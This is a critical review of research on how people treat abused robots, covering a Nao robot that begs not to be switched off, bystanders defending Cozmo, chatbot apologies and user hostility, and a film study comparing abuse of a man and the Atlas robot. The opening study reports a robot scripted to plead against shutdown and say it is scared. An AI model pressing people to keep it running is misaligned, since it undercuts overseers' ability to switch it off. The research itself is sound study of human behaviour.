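In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had 85 people spend about ten minutes with a Nao robot, which either joked and talked about itself or kept strictly to the task. The experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared. Thirteen of these 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10 seconds after an objection and 4.7 seconds without one.

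Keijsers and colleagues list this study among the conflicting evidence. They report that people hesitated longer, and were less inclined to switch the robot off, when a robot without social behaviour protested. They are right about the hesitation, which lasted 14.4 seconds after an objection from the task-focused robot and 6.2 seconds after one from the sociable robot. But the robot's social style had no significant effect on whether people switched it off (p = .240). The objection did have a clear effect, so the study mainly supports the idea that a protest can protect a robot. That protection was limited, since 30 of the 43 people switched the robot off anyway, and some of those who left it on were just curious, surprised or afraid of doing something wrong. Switching off a machine with the experimenter's permission is also very different from bullying it.

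The third study concerned bystanders. In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (2018), Tan, Vázquez and colleagues put 48 people in a room with Cozmo, a small toy robot, and an actor who pretended to be another participant. The actor swore at Cozmo, shook it and knocked it over. For half the participants, Cozmo had reacted happily or sadly to their answers in a memory task, and for the others it had shown no interest. Cozmo responded to the abuse by ignoring the actor, shutting down for 15 seconds, or acting sad and angry.

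Keijsers and her co-authors mention a marginal trend in which bystanders discouraged the abuse more if Cozmo had shown no emotion during the task. Bystanders made an average of 1.71 critical comments when the robot was unemotional and 0.79 when it was emotional (p = .075). But when Tan and colleagues asked participants whether they had intervened, 17 of the 24 who had met the emotional robot said they had, compared with 10 of the 24 who had met the unemotional one (p = .042). These results point in opposite directions, so they don't clearly show whether an emotional robot gets more help.

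Cozmo's response to the abuse did not change how often participants intervened, but they rated the verbal mistreatment as worse when the robot shut down than when it reacted emotionally or not at all. Some participants found its angry noises annoying, and the researchers suspect that an angry robot looked able to defend itself. Because the actor followed a script, the experiment could not show whether any of these responses would have made a real abuser stop.

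### Machines that answer back

More recent studies have focused on the abuser. In *Please Be Nice*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) varied how a robot responded to increasingly severe bullying in a simulated interaction. Empathetic spoken replies quickly reduced people's tendency to bully by making them feel remorse, although the researchers warn that some people's underlying dispositions may override this effect. This is the most direct evidence that a robot's response can reduce abuse, but people in a simulation may be easier to shame than a group of friends showing off in a shopping centre.

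The wrong response from a robot may make abuse worse. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a robot with a female-sounding voice that talked to visitors about a cathedral. Its developers had programmed it to end the conversation if people repeatedly strayed from the subject. When it ended a conversation with one group, a visitor called it "a whore". This is a single incident, and the group had already been testing the robot's limits, so they might have insulted it anyway.

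Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They examined 721,020 chatbot replies, each paired with the user's next message. That message was hostile after 3.16 per cent of replies with an apology and 1.66 per cent of those without one. Refusals also tended to precede hostility. Yet across 24 models, those that apologised more received less hostility after their replies (r = −0.47). A researcher comparing models would therefore conclude that apologies calm people down, while one following individual conversations would conclude that they provoke people.

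Both conclusions are uncertain because something other than the apologies could explain the results. Models that apologise a lot may also be better in other ways or attract calmer users. Within a conversation, a chatbot often apologises because it has just made a mistake or because the user is already angry. When the researchers accounted for whether the user's previous message was hostile, the link between apologies and hostility weakened but did not disappear. They suggest that users get annoyed when a chatbot apologises instead of fixing the problem, as it did in 57 per cent of the genuine apologies they checked. To test this, they propose an experiment that varies how the chatbot replies.

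## Do people think abusing a robot is as wrong as abusing a person?

In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers found that viewers considered bullying a robot about as unacceptable as bullying a man, but were less willing to accept retaliation from the robot than from the man. The first result is less certain than Bartneck and Keijsers suggest, and the second has several possible explanations.

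### A film with two victims

A fair comparison requires the same abuse to be done to a human and a robot. Ethics boards would not let researchers kick a participant, and advanced robots are too expensive to smash. Laboratory experiments therefore use mild abuse, such as withholding money, which may mean little when the victim is a robot. Researchers can show people worse abuse in stories or films, but nobody had convincing footage of a human and a robot being abused in the same way.

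Corridor Digital, a company that makes special-effects videos, produced such footage by accident. The robotics company Boston Dynamics had published videos of its staff kicking a robot to show how well it kept its balance, and many viewers found them cruel. In June 2019 Corridor Digital released a parody in which men torment Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas until it turns on them. To make it, Corridor Digital filmed an actor in a tracksuit, tracked his movements and replaced him with a computer model of the robot. The company gave Bartneck and Keijsers both versions.

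They cut each version into 16 clips. In 14 of them, men abuse the victim. Three of these show only verbal abuse, such as "You are completely useless!", and the others include kicks, spray paint in the face and a gunshot. In the last two, the victim fights back.

Bartneck and Keijsers recruited 166 people from Mechanical Turk and showed each only one version. Participants watched the clips of abuse in random order, then the two clips of fighting back. After each clip, they rated the behaviour on a seven-point scale: forbidden (1), unacceptable, frowned upon, discretionary, suggested, called for and required (7). They also rated how violent and abusive it was, and how much it was meant to harm. The researchers excluded 39 people who had seen the film before or thought the footage unrealistic, which left 59 who had watched the man and 68 who had watched the robot.

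| Behaviour rated | Human victim | Robot victim | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of the victim (127 people) | 2.40 | 2.53 | .275 |
| Abuse of the victim (all 166) | 2.41 | 2.61 | .076 |
| Victim fighting back (127 people) | 3.74 | 2.99 | .003 |

All four average ratings for abuse fell between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". Retaliation by the man was rated close to "discretionary", while retaliation by the robot was rated "frowned upon".

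### How equal were the judgements?

Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that participants considered mistreating a robot as immoral as abusing a human. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove participants judged them equally. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 per cent confidence interval in which robot abuse could be anywhere from 0.1 points less acceptable to almost 0.4 points more acceptable than human abuse.

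That rules out a gap as wide as the one between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". But people's average ratings did not vary much, so a gap of 0.4 points would still be about half a standard deviation. In the full sample, the gap was 0.2 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, roughly as large as the significant effect that the robot's description had in *Pay Them No Mind*. The data therefore fit "roughly as wrong" better than "equally wrong".

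People also disagreed more about the robot than about the human victim. The standard deviation of their ratings was 0.80 for the robot and 0.49 for the human. Presumably, some condemned abuse of the robot as strongly as they would have condemned abuse of a man, while others saw little wrong with it.

The exclusions make the comparison harder to trust. Of the participants excluded for finding the footage unrealistic, 23 had watched the real man and only 11 the computer-generated robot, perhaps because it was easier to see that the man was acting. Participants judged the realism after watching, and their answers seem to have depended on which version they saw, so excluding these people partly undid the random assignment. The excluded participants were also less inclined to anthropomorphise things in general. Bartneck and Keijsers repeated the analysis with everyone included and correctly report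 that no result was statistically significant, but the p-value for the main comparison fell from .275 to .076.

Another problem is that the film matches the two victims partly by making the man act like a robot. The actor moved stiffly because he was standing in for a machine, and he showed at most some disorientation when the others attacked him. Because the clips were in random order, some participants would have seen a bully fire a gun at him and then seen him unharmed in the next clip. Viewers would probably have judged the bullies more harshly if he had screamed or bled.

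Repeated abuse may also have made the robot seem more human. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, note that people may anthropomorphise a robot more when someone abuses it. If so, the ratings of the two victims might have moved closer together as participants watched more clips. Bartneck and Keijsers could check this by comparing ratings of only the first clip each participant saw.

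### Why did the robot's retaliation seem worse?

Bartneck and Keijsers had expected people to judge both victims' retaliation alike. To explain why people judged it differently, they used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case how abusive the retaliation seemed.

Participants rated retaliation 0.74 points less acceptable when it came from the robot than when it came from the man. They also rated the robot's retaliation 1.08 points more abusive. Among participants who had watched the same version, each extra point of abusiveness went with 0.51 points less acceptability. Perceived abusiveness therefore accounts for about −0.55 (1.08 × −0.51) of the total −0.74 difference, or about three quarters. The remaining −0.19 is the direct effect, the difference the model predicts between a man and a robot whose retaliation seemed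 equally abusive.

The direct effect was not significant (p = .393), and Bartneck and Keijsers write in their discussion that the difference was "entirely due" to perceived abusiveness. In their abstract they write "predominately", which is safer. A rough calculation puts the confidence interval for the direct effect at about −0.6 to +0.25, so it could be most of the total effect or zero.

The analysis also does not show that people rejected the robot's behaviour because it seemed abusive. The researchers assigned people to a version at random, which supports the claim that the version affected both ratings, apart from the problem with exclusions. But participants gave both ratings together after each clip. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot hitting people might find its behaviour unacceptable and therefore call it abusive. Calling behaviour "abusive" is also close to making a moral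 judgement, so the analysis may show little more than that people gave similar answers to two similar questions.

Bartneck and Keijsers suggest three reasons for the difference. The first is that people may think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right to defend themselves. They support this with *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), the study of children that Keijsers later used to interpret her experiment with Vector. In the study, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 played with the humanoid Robovie, which a hidden operator controlled. An experimenter then interrupted a game and put the robot in a closet, although it protested that it was scared.

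Only 37 per cent of the 15-year-olds in Kahn and colleagues' study objected to locking Robovie in a closet, although Bartneck and Keijsers write that slightly more than half thought it wrong to lock the robot away or crush it. They also write that few objected to owning Robovie or wanted to pay it or let it vote. The 57 per cent who objected to crushing it were asked about aliens who arrive on an Earth inhabited only by robots. In that scenario, 57 per cent also objected to the aliens making Robovie their servant, and 47 per cent to their selling it. So when the owners were aliens, the teenagers defended Robovie's freedom nearly as often as its safety. Kahn and colleagues questioned only 30 teenagers and did not ask them whether Robovie could have fought back.

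The second reason is that people may expect robots to be rational. Bartneck and Keijsers cite an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues on the trolley dilemma, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of four. People expected a robot, more than a human, to divert the trolley, and blamed it more if it didn't. They might likewise excuse a man who loses his temper after long abuse but not a robot that does the same. This explanation assumes that they saw the retaliation as an outburst, although stopping an attacker can be a calculated decision.

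The third reason is fear, since films and books often show robots rising up against their makers. This fits the finding that the robot's retaliation seemed more abusive, but viewers may also have thought the robot could do more harm. Bartneck and Keijsers stress that the man and the robot did exactly the same things, but a punch from a metal machine could do more damage than the same punch from a man. Comparing the ratings of violence and intention to harm that they collected for the two clips of retaliation would help to show whether viewers thought the robot was more dangerous.

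Later research suggests that people do not object to every robot that uses force. In a survey reported in *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (2023), people in Japan and the United States watched videos of a human or a robot stopping an attacker. The Japanese participants slightly preferred a human defender, while the Americans showed no such preference. The robots in these videos were protecting someone else, so an experiment that varied whom the robot protects could show whether people object to a robot being violent or to it putting itself first.

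### Is the abuse wrong because of the victim or the abuser?

Bartneck and Keijsers also consider why people condemned the abuse of a robot. Viewers might have seen the robot as humanlike, or thought bullying shows something bad about the bully, whatever the victim is. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has defended the second view. In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (2020), he asks readers to imagine a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black. The man is polite to the white robot but swears at the black one and beats it. Neither robot feels anything, but Sparrow expects many people to call the man's behaviour racist and wrong.

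One familiar explanation is that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people, as Immanuel Kant argued about cruelty to animals. Sparrow does not want to rely on this, because researchers have argued for decades over whether violent games and films make people violent. He instead uses virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they reveal. On this view, only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, so the enjoyment is bad even if it never leads to anything worse.

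Sparrow does not think that kindness to a robot deserves praise. He argues that a hopelessly incompetent attempt at murder still shows a murderous character, whereas a hopeless attempt to help shows a poor grasp of the situation, which is incompatible with virtue. He admits that he has not tested how many people share his intuitions. Researchers could test this by adding kind acts to an experiment like Bartneck and Keijsers's. If his intuitions are common, people would probably condemn cruelty to a human and to a robot about equally but praise kindness mainly when a human receives it.

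Bartneck and Keijsers think their results favour anthropomorphism over Sparrow's view. They argue that if people simply condemned abusive behaviour, they should have judged the man's and the robot's retaliation alike. This argument doesn't work against Sparrow. In the first 14 clips, the same men do the bullying in both versions, so judgements of their character should be the same. In the last two, the aggressor is a man in one version and a robot in the other, so Sparrow's account of human character gives no reason to expect equal ratings. The result also fits poorly with anthropomorphism, because people who saw the robot as humanlike should have been more willing to let it defend itself.

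Bartneck and Keijsers could test their explanation more directly with a questionnaire that participants filled in about the victim's mind. If anthropomorphism explains the ratings, participants who attributed more mind to the robot should have condemned its abuse more. The researchers report that the questionnaire was reliable but give no results from it.

People's stated reasons give Sparrow some support. In the 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, each participant watched a video of someone mistreating a spider-like robot, a two-legged robot or a humanoid. Those who saw the spider-like robot mostly talked about machines and property, while those who saw either of the other robots often judged the people involved. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" So a humanlike body may make people think of bullying, which may lead them to judge the bully. In that case, both explanations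 would be partly right.

However, the videos differed in more than the robots. In the spider video, a person tore off the robot's legs one by one, which several viewers took for a test. In the other two, people laughed as they kicked and pushed the robot. The laughter alone could have made viewers think about character. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports more anger over the two-legged robot (4.19) and the humanoid (4.12) than over the spider (3.04). But its sample matches the 2026 one in size, average age and gender split, so this is probably the same experiment and not a replication.

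### Disapproval and distress

A 1News television report in July 2020 said that people have "just as strong a reaction" to the abuse of a robot as to the abuse of a person, and that most participants were just as disturbed by it. Bartneck and Keijsers had asked how acceptable the behaviour was, not how upset people felt. The report also gave the impression that participants saw both victims, and it left out the clips in which the victim fights back. That omission was odd because Bartneck told the reporter that robots need a strategy for responding to abuse, and his results suggest that hitting back would be a poor one.

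Keijsers said that when the men smashed a bottle on the robot's head, she thought it no longer looked scientific. The film made her slightly uneasy, she added, although "I know I should know better". Bartneck similarly said that such reactions make no rational sense because a robot has no pain, dignity or feelings. He also discussed the paper on RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster.

A later study did measure distress, and its results contradict the news report. In *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions*, a 2022 workshop paper with a 2023 conference version, Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues analysed responses from 417 people, mostly young adults. Each watched one 11-second video of a man attacking another man, a woman, or a Nao robot presented as male or female. He pushed the victim against a table, put a plastic bag over their head and tightened a rope around their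 neck. People who saw the robot abused found it upsetting, but they felt less distress, empathy and sympathy than those who saw a human victim. Participants were more distressed when the victim, human or robot, was presented as female.

The choice of suffocation as the abuse may have widened the gap between humans and robots, because it can kill a person but has no effect on a machine that doesn't breathe. The two studies are still compatible, since someone can feel less sorry for a robot than for a man and disapprove of the attacker just as much. Sparrow's account explains why.

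Garcia Goo and colleagues also found that people who scored higher on hostile sexism, or on support for social hierarchies, had less sympathy for the victims and found the abuse funnier, yet credited the victims with more capacity to feel. This doesn't fit Keijsers's hypothesis about dehumanisation. These are correlations across both human and robot victims, and they concern watching abuse rather than committing it. But they suggest that some people are indifferent to suffering they believe is real, and that making a robot seem more sensitive would do little to make them more sympathetic.

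Onlookers' reactions could influence what happens next, even though people who condemned abuse in the Vector experiment were no less likely to belittle the robot themselves. A 2025 study led by Taeshik Gong at Hanyang University ERICA in South Korea examined customers who see someone else mistreat a service robot. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), some copied the aggressor, while others felt empathy and treated the robot more kindly. Their response depended largely on how humanlike the robot looked and on their own moral identity.
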